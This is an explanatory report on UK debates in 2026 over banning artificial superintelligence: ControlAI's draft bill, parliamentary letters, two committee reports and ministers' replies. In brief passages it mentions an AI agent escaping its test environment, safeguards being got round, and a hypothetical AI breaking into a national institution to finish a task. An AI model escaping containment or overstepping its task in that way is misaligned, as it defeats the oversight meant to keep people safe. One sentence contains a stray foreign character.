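### The drafting of the bill and its place in the queue

ControlAI wrote the bill with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The actor and author Stephen Fry had urged MPs to introduce it, in a comment that ControlAI published. MLex reported in *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) that the group released the bill's text the day before Sobel's speech. Backbench MPs have no government lawyers to help them, so outside groups often draft their bills.

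ControlAI and several news reports call the measure the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, but Parliament lists it as the Artificial Superintelligence Bill (bill number 4288). According to the official summary, quoted in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026), the bill would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". Parliament does not appear to have printed a full text, so the detailed provisions exist only in ControlAI's draft, which Sobel could change before Parliament prints the bill.

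The bill's second reading was set for Friday 13 November. In late October, UK Parliament listed it twelfth of 28 bills for that day, so it almost certainly had no debate. The MP in charge of a bill that isn't debated can name another day. UK Parliament listed 28 private members' bills for 4 December, including 15 from the November list, but Sobel's was not among them.

### What ControlAI's draft would prohibit

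ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or render ineffective the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not mention intelligence or how the system compares with people.

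The bill would make it a crime to develop such a system intentionally, to act with reckless disregard for the risk of developing one, or to deploy or operate one. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary safety code would be a defence to a charge of intentional development.

A ban limited to finished superintelligence would be hard to enforce, because it might be too late to stop a system by the time inspectors could prove it was superintelligent. ControlAI's draft therefore also covers three kinds of "precursor".

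- **Resources.** The main one is computing power. Large suppliers would have to record who uses their AI chips, how much they use and, where known, for what purpose. Any supplier that suspected a crime would have to report it.
- **Skills.** The draft lists four abilities that an AI system might exercise without meaningful human direction: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring large sums of money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. Developers would have to take precautions against material improvement in any of them.
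- **Accelerants.** These are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The draft names one, AI research that AI systems carry out largely by themselves, and makes it a crime to pursue it.

The maximum sentence for developing, deploying or operating superintelligence would be life imprisonment. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, the same formula as in the Online Safety Act 2023. The court would also have to confiscate the models, data, code and hardware involved and normally order their destruction. The same penalties would apply to automated AI research.

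Most of the powers would go to the home secretary rather than the ministers responsible for AI. Inspectors could enter business premises, make a company hand over an AI system for testing, and forbid the company to watch or record the tests. That would be a large change from AISI's voluntary arrangements. Lloyd noted a September 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

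The home secretary could also suspend an activity if they reasonably believed that it broke the law and might contribute to superintelligence. Under a separate emergency power, the home secretary could order a company to stop work for up to six months if one of the four skills in its system approached a dangerous level, even if the company had not broken the law. The home secretary could renew the order after giving Parliament reasons.

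The last main part of the draft would give the government a legal duty to seek a worldwide ban with inspections. Ministers would have to hold at least two meetings on the ban each year. The government would also have to prepare in case somebody builds a superintelligence anyway, including by holding exercises every six months. A court could check whether the meetings had taken place, but it could hardly ensure that they led to a ban.

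### From rules for companies to a ban on a kind of system

Labour had promised to regulate companies that would keep developing powerful models, and the ControlAI statement called for no more than that. The LabourList article of December 2025 called for the promised bill to include a ban on superintelligence, and by September 2026 Sobel had put the ban in a separate bill.

MPs seeking a ban on superintelligence still want wider AI regulation as well. On 14 September, six days after introducing the bill, Sobel用 his position as chair of a parliamentary committee to call for a comprehensive AI law and a single AI regulator (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). In October the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake planned to ask the Commons for both binding rules on the most powerful systems and limits on superintelligence (Mansfield, *Ben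 Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, 2026).

ControlAI's draft would impose different requirements on developers than the modest frontier law that Peter Kyle outlined before the 2024 election, as the table shows.

| | Frontier law as Kyle outlined it | ControlAI's draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | The few companies with the most powerful models | Any person or organisation, including the government |
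| Training a stronger general model | Allowed, with test data shared | Allowed, with precautions against gains in four listed skills |
| Letting AI carry out AI research | Not mentioned | A crime if AI does much of the work and no person approves each main stage in advance |
| Building superintelligence | Not mentioned | A crime, with a sentence of up to life |

Under Kyle's plan, a London laboratory that trained a successor to its best model would test the new model for dangerous abilities and send the results to the government. It could then release the model, unless Parliament had added a power to block the release.

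Under ControlAI's draft, the laboratory would have to start much earlier, by filtering its training data to remove material likely to teach the four skills and checking that its training methods did not reward them. It would also have to manage other abilities that might carry over to those skills, such as programming, since a model that writes software well is usually good at finding weaknesses in it. If the finished model turned out to be materially better at breaking into computers, a court would presume that the laboratory had run a substantial risk of helping to develop superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that a reasonable developer would have acted differently.

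These rules would affect much current AI work. Leading companies compete to make models better at programming and use them heavily in their own research. They could continue much of this if employees approved each stage, but that would slow them down, and they would need legal advice on what counts as a stage. A security firm that trained an AI to break into banks' systems with the banks' permission might commit a serious crime, because the AI could also break in without permission and good intentions would be no defence.

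The ban is therefore wider than the one-line summary of the bill suggests, and its rules on skills amount to a strict frontier law. But the bill leaves out much of what other campaigners wanted from the promised law. The draft does not mention AISI, although the home secretary could delegate enforcement to it. It does not require companies to publish their safety tests or to get approval before an ordinary release. It also omits the licensing system in ControlAI's own plan. Passing the draft in full would not by itself meet the requests that Sarah Olney and Anneliese Dodds made in 2025.

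ControlAI's draft also has no procedure for lifting the ban, unlike the temporary ban that Ben Lake proposed in December 2025. The draft would outlaw any system able to overpower the state, even if its makers had proved they could control it, and Parliament would have to pass another act to allow such a system. A permanent rule is harder for companies to lobby away, but it gives them no reward for solving the safety problem.

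### The September letter

The letter of 11 September asked Burnham to support Sobel's bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. ControlAI published it, and the Guardian reported it first. According to Stan, the signatories included 15 former ministers and Lord Butler of Brockwell, a former head of the civil service. They came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats, the Scottish National Party and elsewhere. John McDonnell, Lord Goldsmith, Baroness Foster and the broadcaster Floella Benjamin, who sits in the Lords, also signed.

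The letter called for "a coalition of the willing" to deal with superintelligence as a national and international security threat. That usually means a group of countries that act together without waiting for everyone else. The G20, by contrast, includes most of the world's largest economies, including the United States and China, and its leaders issue joint statements by consensus. Its presidency would let Burnham put superintelligence on the agenda, but a G20 statement would not be a binding treaty, and any large member could weaken the wording. A coalition could move faster, but without the United States and China, it would leave out the countries where companies do most frontier development.

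Baroness Berger told Fortune in July that global regulation would be hard but "must urgently be the goal". In the January debate on a moratorium, Lord Hunt pointed to arms agreements that more than 98% of the world's nations had ratified, according to Parallel Parliament. Those agreements show that rivals can give up a dangerous technology together. But governments expect large economic gains from more capable AI, which they didn't expect from most of the weapons they agreed to ban. They also disagree about where useful AI ends and superintelligence begins.

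The international request was easier for Burnham to meet than the request to back the bill. On 30 November he told MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and that countries should agree to keep humans in control (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). Such an agreement would not necessarily ban any system, so it would meet only part of what the letter asked for.

### Comparing the letter with the ControlAI statement

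The letter had fewer signatories than the ControlAI statement's 125, but only MPs and peers signed it, so it is fairer to compare it with the statement's 93 signatories at Westminster. The letter had at least three-quarters as many, even though its request was much more demanding.

The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the statement was, because its signatories asked the prime minister to back a particular bill. It shows that dozens of MPs and peers from several parties, including people who had run government departments, were willing to back a ban in public.

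The letter does not show that three-quarters of the statement's supporters wanted a ban, because some of its signatories had not supported the statement. Benjamin, for example, is not on ControlAI's published list of supporters, though Butler, McDonnell, Goldsmith and Foster are. Nor does the letter show that the statement's other supporters rejected the ban. ControlAI had collected signatures for the statement over about a year and a half, but the letter came out three days after Sobel introduced the bill, so some people may have missed the email or been away.

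The letter's signatories did not necessarily support every clause of the bill. Parliament had not printed the text, and a former minister could sensibly endorse a ban on superintelligence without wanting life sentences for automated AI research. The 70 signatories were about 5% of the roughly 1,450 MPs and peers, and some sat in the Lords, so they could not have helped the bill through its second reading in the Commons.

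### Defining superintelligence in law

A criminal law has to tell people what they must not do, and experts do not agree on what superintelligence is. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026) records one peer telling the Lords in January that the best definition came from Google DeepMind, whose scale runs from AI at the level of an unskilled person to AI that outperforms every human. The scale also separates general systems from those built for a single task. Without that distinction, a ban on AI that outperforms people would outlaw AlphaFold, a valuable scientific tool that already predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human.

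ControlAI's draft avoids this problem by defining superintelligence by what it could do to the state. AlphaFold cannot defeat the army or evade the police, so it would plainly be legal. The definition also improves on the one in the shutdown amendment, which, as ControlAI quotes it, required a system to "upend international stability". A British court would find it very hard to decide whether a system could do that.

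The new wording also has problems. It does not require the system to act by itself, so a hacking tool that criminals direct at the Ministry of Defence might "circumvent" the authorities and seriously damage national security, although few people would call it superintelligent. The test also depends on how good Britain's defences are. An AI agent that could paralyse a badly protected police network would be illegal, but might become legal once the police had repaired the network. Developers cannot know how secure the government's systems are, and the government would be unwise to disclose this.

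Supporters can reply that English law already uses broad standards for serious crimes. Dangerous driving means driving far below the standard of a competent and careful driver, and juries apply that without a formula. Ministers could also set test thresholds in regulations, which courts would treat as evidence that one of the four skills had improved. But jurors can't rely on experience to recognise a superintelligence, as they can with careful driving, because nobody has seen one. Since the offence carries a life sentence, Parliament would need to tighten the definition, at least by requiring that the system can do the damage without human direction.

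### How much a British ban could achieve

Companies train most frontier models abroad, so a ban limited to Britain might seem to have little effect. ControlAI's draft would not punish anyone for work done wholly outside the UK, so, like the shutdown amendment, it could do nothing about a dangerous system in Virginia.

The ban would still apply to more than British data centres. Work would count as taking place in the UK if a substantial part of its technical, computing, operational or organisational steps took place there. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so engineers there could come within the law even if their model ran on computers abroad. The UK also hosts significant computing capacity, much of it under foreign ownership or control, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*. That limits Britain's ability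 to rely on those machines, but the ban would cover what companies do with them in the UK.

The main purpose of a domestic ban would be diplomatic, because the UK would have a better case for asking other countries to give up developing superintelligence if it had already done so itself. A guest commentary for RUSI, a defence and security think tank in London, supported starting with a ban in the UK and called the development of superintelligence an "unprecedented security threat". Sobel conceded in July that the bill might not produce a treaty on its own.

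In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders also announced legislation on 3 September to permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A new agency would monitor frontier models and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and companies that evaded the ban would face what the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* calls the "corporate death penalty". An American ban would matter far more than a British one because so many of the leading companies are in the United States. But Pinsent Masons thought the bill was unlikely to progress given the Trump administration's support for AI development. A British law would have strengthened Sanders's argument without removing that obstacle.

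A ban might also drive work abroad. In the January debate, the government argued that Britain's security depends on being competitive in AI and that "it matters who influences and builds the models", according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). The minister cited more than £500 million for British AI start-ups and five zones for new data centres. Researchers who left for California would do the same work there, and Britain would lose tax revenue, expertise and some of its influence over how companies develop AI.

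This is a weak argument against a ban on superintelligence alone. Very little British AI work is meant to produce a system that could overpower the police and the army, and the country would gain nothing from hosting that work. The argument is much stronger against the rules on precursors, because they would affect ordinary frontier models. A company could avoid them by moving its programming and research teams overseas, and many of its staff would probably rather move than work under the threat of a life sentence. ControlAI could answer that there will be no agreement unless one country goes first, but how much the UK would lose by going first would depend on how broadly Parliament wrote the precursor rules.

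### The extinction estimates and the case for resilience

In his speech, Sobel said the heads of AI companies put the chance that superintelligence "ends all human life" at between 10% and 25%, according to UnHerd (2026). Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, believed there was a more than 10% chance that AI could pose such a risk within ten years. These figures are informed opinions and deserve some weight. But nobody can calculate the probability from past cases, because there are none, and the people who give the numbers often have different events and periods in mind.

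The extinction estimates matter less to the bill than to the speeches about it. ControlAI's draft does not mention extinction, and its definition requires only serious damage to national security. In Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a member of the Lords quotes AISI's warning, which gives no percentage, that the worst case could be a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is tiny could support the ban on those grounds. Someone who accepts the 25% figure could still oppose it, because that figure does not show how far a British law would reduce the danger.

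After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning, the broadcaster Timandra Harkness wrote in UnHerd, doubting that even a superintelligent AI could kill everyone. Harkness pointed out that humanity had survived plagues, ice ages and nuclear bombs. That record is only mildly reassuring, because a plague does not plan and people have never faced an opponent more capable than themselves.

Harkness's practical argument is better. Harkness called attempts to prevent the development of increasingly autonomous AI "futile" and said governments should protect the systems such an AI might attack. A fire at one electricity substation had closed Heathrow Airport, and a failure of Spain's power grid had blacked out the Iberian Peninsula. Stronger infrastructure would help against fires, criminals and hostile states as well as AI, and Britain could build it without an international agreement. Harkness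 also wanted the law to hold people responsible for the AI they set in motion.

Sobel's shutdown amendment had a similar aim, and a government could both protect power grids and ban superintelligence. Resilience would be most useful against today's AI agents and less useful against the systems covered by ControlAI's definition, which could outmanoeuvre the people running the defences. Making users responsible also has limits. Harkness accepted that it may be unclear who should go to court when an AI system breaks into a national institution because that is the easiest way to finish a simple task. Harkness offered little evidence that prevention must fail, and did not address Lord Goldsmith's point that governments could monitor the chips and data centres.

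## Two parliamentary committees that called for an AI law

In autumn 2026 two select committees told the government to legislate on AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which draws its members from both Houses, published its report on 14 September. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (the business committee) followed on 18 November. The human rights committee wanted a wide law covering both companies that build AI and organisations that use it. The business committee concentrated on frontier AI, so its proposals are much closer to what Labour promised.

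### What a committee report adds to a list of names

A parliamentarian could sign the ControlAI statement after hearing only one side of the argument. But members of a select committee question witnesses who disagree, usually in public, and then have to agree on a report that the government is expected to answer. The formal minutes list any votes on the wording, so a member can put an objection on record.

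The Joint Committee on Human Rights has twelve members: six Labour, three Conservative, two Liberal Democrat, and Lord Alton of Liverpool, who sits with no party. It opened its inquiry in July 2025. According to *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings with academics, campaigners, lawyers, regulators, large technology firms and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

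The business committee worked much faster. On 13 October 2026 it questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. It questioned AISI and senior officials last, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee's chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, said the officials admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act. Members agreed their report four weeks later. They could also draw on earlier hearings, including one in April with the computer scientists Neil Lawrence and Wendy Hall, when the committee was called the Business and Trade Committee. Four weeks is still a short time to test detailed proposals, and the committee has kept its inquiry open so that it can return to them.

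Both committees had members with ties to the campaigns. Alex Sobel chaired the human rights committee when it agreed its report on 9 September, the day after he introduced the superintelligence bill. Sir Desmond Swayne, who had signed the ControlAI statement and sponsored the shutdown amendment, was also a member. Chris Bloore, another sponsor of the amendment, sits on the business committee. Sobel must have had some influence over his committee's report, but he was one of twelve members, and Lord Alton had chaired at least one of the main hearings.

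### The human rights committee's case for a wide law

The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026) reported that, when the report came out, Sobel said "nowhere in the world, including the UK" has an approach to AI law that is "fit for purpose". His committee had found many British laws that might apply to AI, but called them "patchy and confused" as a whole. Its examples included software that profiles prisoners in ways that harm Black and minority ethnic people most, systems that flag workers for discipline without good reason, and cameras that recognise faces in public places without consent.

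Suppose a warehouse company rents an AI system that picks out workers for disciplinary action, and the system is unfair to older staff. A worker who receives a warning may not know that software was involved. If she finds out, her employer probably cannot explain the result, because such systems are opaque even to their users. The developer is best placed to find and fix the fault, but its contract may leave the employer liable. The worker could complain to the equality regulator or the data protection regulator, but no body coordinates the two.

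The committee thought developers had "far too much freedom" to pass liability down the chain in this way. It wanted whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it, which in this example would often be the developer. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counted 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for developers and a ban on emotion inference software, which claims to detect people's feelings. The committee asked for a dedicated AI bill that would ban the most dangerous uses and regulate others according to their risk, with strong sanctions.

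The committee also wanted a new regulator. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) describes it as a single independent body, set up by statute, that would take complaints about AI, monitor risks, write codes of practice and penalise companies that broke the rules.

The existing regulators were less keen. According to the transcript of *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), the committee had questioned three of them in February: the communications regulator Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. None of the three can approve or refuse a new AI product before it goes on sale. But Computer Weekly reported that they preferred a body that would coordinate their work to a single "super-regulator", because AI is a general-purpose technology. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour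 member of the committee, compared AI with medicines, another large industry that does enormous good and can do a lot of damage. She said no developed country would go without a medicines regulator, even though other bodies look after patients' privacy and rights.

The regulators had an obvious interest in keeping their own powers, but their point is reasonable for an AI system with one job. Ofcom and the equality commission would both have to learn about the warehouse software, and only one would have much use for what it learned. Chakrabarti's comparison works better for the general models on which such systems are built. A single fault in one of these models can spread to thousands of products in many sectors, and no existing regulator is responsible for finding it. The comparison is weaker for the approval process, because a medicines regulator tests a drug for a stated use, while the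 developer of a general model cannot list all its uses in advance.

The human rights committee's law would also cover frontier developers, because they supply many of the systems that cause these harms. The committee chose this scope partly because the promised frontier bill looked narrow. According to a transcript on the UK Parliament website, a witness had told the committee that the government described the bill's subject as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and that people expected the bill to do little about systems such as ChatGPT. Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights* reported that other experts told the inquiry the government's approach was "deregulatory" and would fail to deal with harms that can spread very quickly.

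A wide law could still leave out the dangers that worry ControlAI. A developer might carefully check its model for racial bias but never test whether the model could break out of its test environment. The committee did note that nobody in Britain has the legal power to test an AI system before release or block one that poses an unacceptable risk. The business committee examined this problem in much more detail.

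### The ten gaps in *Guardrails for growth*

*Guardrails for growth* makes an economic case for regulation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued that Britain will benefit from AI only if people trust it enough to use it, and that recent incidents had damaged that trust. Using OECD estimates, it calculated that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to the economy, though the low end of the range would be about £12 billion. Narayan had similarly told the human rights committee that the country would capture the opportunity "only if people adopt it with trust", according to the UK Parliament transcript. The minister and the business committee disagreed about whether trust requires a new law. The OECD estimates cannot settle that because they don't measure how much of the gain depends on regulation.

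The committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for frontier AI. They are easier to follow in the order they would affect a model.

| Stage | What the committee found missing or too weak |
|---|---|
| Setting the limits | Definitions of acceptable harm and thresholds for risk |
| Training and use inside the company | Controls on training, internal use and containment |
| Before release | Legal powers of access to models; independent checks of safety claims; evidence of safety |
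| Release and afterwards | Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse; compulsory incident reports; power to restrict or halt a model |
| When something goes wrong | Liability and redress; protection for whistleblowers |

No British law limits how much risk a frontier model may pose. Under commitments that companies signed in Seoul in 2024, each developer sets its own thresholds. The committee wanted ministers to set them instead, advised by researchers and accountable to Parliament. Most of the other gaps depend on this missing limit, because a regulator cannot fail a model without a standard to judge it against. AISI can measure how much a model would help someone trying to make a biological weapon, but how much help to tolerate is a political decision, and ministers may prefer to leave it to the companies.

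**Training and use inside the company.** Developers often use a new model internally before releasing it, including to build the next one. A law that applied only from release would not cover anything that went wrong before then, such as the escape of OpenAI's agent from a test in July 2026. The committee wanted controls on training and internal use, and "enforceable containment", meaning legally binding rules for keeping a system inside a secure environment. These rules would be among the hardest to enforce, because outsiders cannot see how a company uses its own models and much of that work takes place in the United States.

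If AISI had a legal right to access models before release, it would no longer need developers' consent, at least from companies that want to do business in Britain.

The committee also found independent checks lacking. Access would be of limited use without them, because a developer mostly tests its own model and writes its own safety report. Outside evaluators cannot always publish what they find. Byrne told Andy Burnham on 30 November that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Byrne (2026) published the exchange as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

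Requiring evidence of safety before release would go further because, under a strong version of the rule, developers would have to show that their models were safe enough, as drug companies already do with their drugs. At present, a government that wanted to stop a model would have to show that it was dangerous. If Parliament asked for real proof, which AISI says nobody can yet give for more powerful models, the rule might amount to a ban on the most advanced systems. If it asked only for a well-written safety case, companies could comply without learning much about their models.

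Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Companies and researchers can adapt such models cheaply and keep their data on their own computers. But the developer cannot recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. The committee called this "irreversible release" and wanted stronger protection. A power to halt a model does little once its weights are online, so any effective check has to come before then. The committee was particularly concerned about Chinese developers, whose models are cheap and increasingly open. A British rule could stop a London laboratory from publishing its weights, but British users could still download a Chinese model.

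A power to restrict or halt models would be much more useful for those that stay on a company's own servers. If AISI thinks such a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees, the developer can release it anyway. Ministers' proposed powers in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill target essential services and their suppliers, so they are a poor substitute for a power to stop a general release.

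If companies had to report incidents, the authorities would know when to use that power. Companies now decide whether to tell the government that an agent has escaped or that somebody has got round a model's safeguards. They have good commercial reasons to keep quiet, although all the others could learn from one company's near miss.

Like the human rights committee, the committee judged the means of holding companies liable and compensating victims when something goes wrong to be inadequate. It also thought that whistleblowers had too little protection. British law protects workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, but an AI researcher who fears a risk that no law yet forbids may not know whether that protection applies, and could lose a great deal of money by guessing wrong. Stronger protection would also help with several of the other gaps, since employees are often the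 only people who know how a company is using a model internally.

### A duty to prevent harm and a separate regulator

The business committee did not think any single kind of law would fill all ten gaps. It suggested five approaches that might have to work together: specific rules for known risks, a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for people who misuse models, and an international convention on AI safety.

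The duty to prevent harm is the most important of these for the promised frontier bill, because it would bind the developers themselves. It resembles workplace safety law. Since 1974 British employers have had a general duty to protect their staff as far as is reasonably practicable, and Parliament has not had to pass a new act for every new machine. A similar duty on AI developers could cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet. However, companies would not know exactly what the duty required until a regulator published guidance or a court decided a case, and with frontier AI the first case might follow a disaster. That is a good reason to combine the duty with specific rules on access, incident reports and testing, as the committee proposed.

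The breadth of the package also lets ministers avoid its hardest parts. The committee asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together. Ministers could publish one fairly quickly and claim to have accepted the report's approach, while putting off the duty to prevent harm for another year. They could have refused a request for one short frontier bill more easily, but would have found it harder to satisfy that request by publishing a document.

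The committee wrote that AISI "is not a regulator", which suggests that a separate regulator would enforce any such law. It wanted to protect the voluntary cooperation from companies and the ability to attract talent on which AISI's work has depended. Regulatory powers could put that cooperation at risk, and the Tony Blair Institute had opposed them on similar grounds. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

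In a briefing on its plan for Britain, ControlAI had instead asked the government to turn AISI into an independent regulator that could set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. This has the advantage of using existing expertise. A new regulator would have to compete with AISI and the companies for a small number of specialists.

Separating the two bodies would only partly protect AISI's relationship with the companies. A regulator without its own laboratory would probably ask AISI to test models for it, and developers would then know that anything they showed AISI could be used as evidence against them. The law would have to specify which findings AISI must pass on. For example, it could require AISI to report an immediate danger but let it keep ordinary research discussions confidential.

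Parliament might also find a statutory body easier to question. In a September letter on Parliament's website, the business committee complained that AISI had left its July request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months. The date AISI eventually offered fell in the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. AISI did appear at the October hearing, but the episode suggests an informal relationship with Parliament is not always enough.

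### The proposed laws compared

The two reports brought the number of competing proposals for an AI law to at least four. The details of the superintelligence bill in the table come from the draft that ControlAI published.

| | Labour's manifesto pledge | Human rights committee | Business committee | Superintelligence bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The few companies developing the most powerful models | Developers and the organisations that use their systems | Mainly frontier developers, plus people who misuse models | Anyone developing or running superintelligence in the UK |
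| Main risk | Unsafe development and use, with no detail | Discrimination, loss of privacy and lack of redress | Misuse, cyber-attacks and loss of control | AI that could overpower the state |
| Main powers | "Binding regulation", with no detail | Bans on the most dangerous uses, due diligence, sanctions | A duty to prevent harm, with powers over access, evidence, incidents and release | Criminal ban, inspections and emergency orders to stop work |
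| Regulator | None named | A new single body for AI | Reasoning favours a body separate from AISI | The home secretary, who could delegate |

Of the three, the business committee's proposals come closest to a detailed version of the manifesto pledge. They would put legal duties on frontier developers without banning their work. Ministers' argument that existing regulators know their own sectors best is stronger against the human rights committee's proposal, which would put a new body above regulators that already handle discrimination and data protection.

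Parliament could pass both committees' proposals, which overlap on liability, developers' responsibilities and checks before release. It would need to decide whether one regulator could handle both. Investigating a biased recruitment tool takes different skills from testing whether a model can hack into a power station, and a body responsible for both might neglect whichever attracted less public attention.

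### Which campaigners' ideas the committees took up

Former employees of AI companies appear to have had the clearest influence on the business committee. They testified at its opening hearing, and its report called for better protection for whistleblowers and for controls on what companies do with models before release. Both ideas were also familiar to AI safety researchers, so the committee might have included them without the former employees' testimony.

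Trade unions had less visible success. The Trades Union Congress sent its proposals for a law on AI at work to the business committee's inquiry into the future of the workforce, but none of the ten gaps deals specifically with employment. The human rights committee was more receptive to worries about work and discrimination. Its written evidence included a submission from ECNL, a European group that provides legal support to civil society. ECNL's *Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025) argued that closing gaps in regulation was key to protecting people's rights. The committee reached a very similar conclusion, but many of its other witnesses had also argued for this.

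The summaries of both reports omit ControlAI's most distinctive demands. Neither summary mentions superintelligence, even though Sobel chaired one of the committees, or proposes making AISI the regulator. The human rights committee called for bans on dangerous uses of AI, such as emotion inference, but not on building AI above a certain level of ability. The closest match is in foreign policy. The September letter had asked Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an agreement on superintelligence, and the business committee invited evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety during the same presidency. But Burnham had already promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, so the committee may have been following him rather than the letter.

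### When the government has to reply

The government had until 14 November to answer the human rights committee. On the day of publication, a government spokesperson said Britain had "the best-resourced security institute in the world". The statement did not address the committee's complaint that AISI has no statutory powers, or the harms to workers and prisoners, which are largely outside AISI's work on frontier risks.

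Ministers have until 18 January 2027 to answer the business committee. Before the committee reported, Narayan (2026) had written to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which neither promised a law nor ruled one out. Byrne thought the principles Burnham announced on 30 November echoed the report, but ministers will have to address each of its recommendations in their formal reply.

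## What ministers said and did in reply

Keir Starmer's government told campaigners that existing rules covered AI. Andy Burnham's government spoke far more bluntly about the dangers of frontier AI. By the start of December 2026, it had announced new funding, a cabinet committee and a plan for an international agreement. Neither government introduced the frontier AI bill or formally withdrew the promise.

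### Starmer's government and the lapsed testing law

The government gave its "existing rules" answer in December 2025, when ControlAI announced that more than 100 parliamentarians had signed its statement. Some of those rules apply to developers, who have to follow data protection law if they train a model on personal information. But the signatories had asked about the dangers of the most powerful models, and no existing law requires developers to check whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon.

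Liz Kendall suggested that month that there would be no general AI law in this Parliament, but this did not rule out a short law on frontier developers. Ministers later worked on compulsory testing of models before release, but the Guardian reported in September 2026 that this work had lapsed.

Compulsory testing was probably the easiest of the campaigners' demands for ministers to accept. AISI was already testing most of the leading models, so the main change would have been to stop companies from refusing tests or handing over models only after release. Ministers published neither a draft nor a consultation paper, so nobody outside government could tell which models the law would have covered or what would have happened to a model that failed.

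Burnham then abolished the department that had been responsible for the bill. Within two days of his taking office, the government faced an urgent question in the Lords about its funding and strategy for AI and science (Saran, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, 2026).

### A refusal and several open doors

Burnham's government gave its clearest answer to any of the campaigns on 8 September 2026, the day Alex Sobel introduced the superintelligence bill. It would not support a ban but was "exploring" narrower action on risks to national security, Figueiredo reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). After the September letter from more than 70 MPs and peers, the government still held that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

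Ministers' offer of narrower action was much vaguer than their refusal. It could have meant a power to block one dangerous supplier or a set of duties for every frontier developer. By October ministers were adding powers over suppliers and AI companies to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, so they were ready to legislate when they could justify it on national security grounds.

Liam Byrne, the chair of the business committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, on 16 September to find out what else ministers were planning. Narayan replied a week later and confirmed that he had not sent his cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation the week before. He had instead published an article in *The Times*, and he enclosed a copy as a statement of the government's approach. He wrote that ministers would "examine carefully" how existing institutions and rules needed to respond, while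 ruling nothing out. He did not say when the examination would end or whether the government would publish the result.

Burnham was bolder in principle when he spoke abroad. In September he told the United Nations General Assembly that Britain should be an "honest broker" and help draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Hours earlier, Donald Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence".

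Wingate (2026), in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, reported on 22 September that Britain had not signed a declaration, led by Finland, that AI must remain under human control. Burnham adopted the same principle two months later. The declaration also called for mandatory steps before developers release their models, and a government that signed it would have found it hard to explain why its own law did not require them.

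At Labour's party conference, Narayan claimed that superintelligence was in effect already banned, which is difficult to defend. No act of Parliament prohibits it, and the human rights committee had just pointed out that nobody in Britain had the legal power to block a dangerous system before release. A developer might commit an offence if its system broke into other people's computers, but prosecutors could act only after the break-in. Campaigners want the law to apply before anyone has built a system capable of overpowering the state. In answering Sobel, the government also called a ban the wrong approach, which ministers would have had little reason to do if his bill mostly restated existing law.

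### Narayan's speech of 12 October

Ministers had also said that they would not bring in a bill for its own sake. Narayan expanded on that argument at Imperial College London on 12 October, starting with the Industrial Revolution. He said Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. That began to change in 1833, when the country got its first four factory inspectors. He concluded that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws, and presented AISI, with its hundred or so specialists, as the modern equivalent of those inspectors.

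The comparison helps the campaigners at least as much as it helps him. Parliament created the inspectors through the Factory Act 1833, which also gave them the right to enter a mill without its owner's consent. AISI has the experts but no such right, so it can inspect a company only by invitation.

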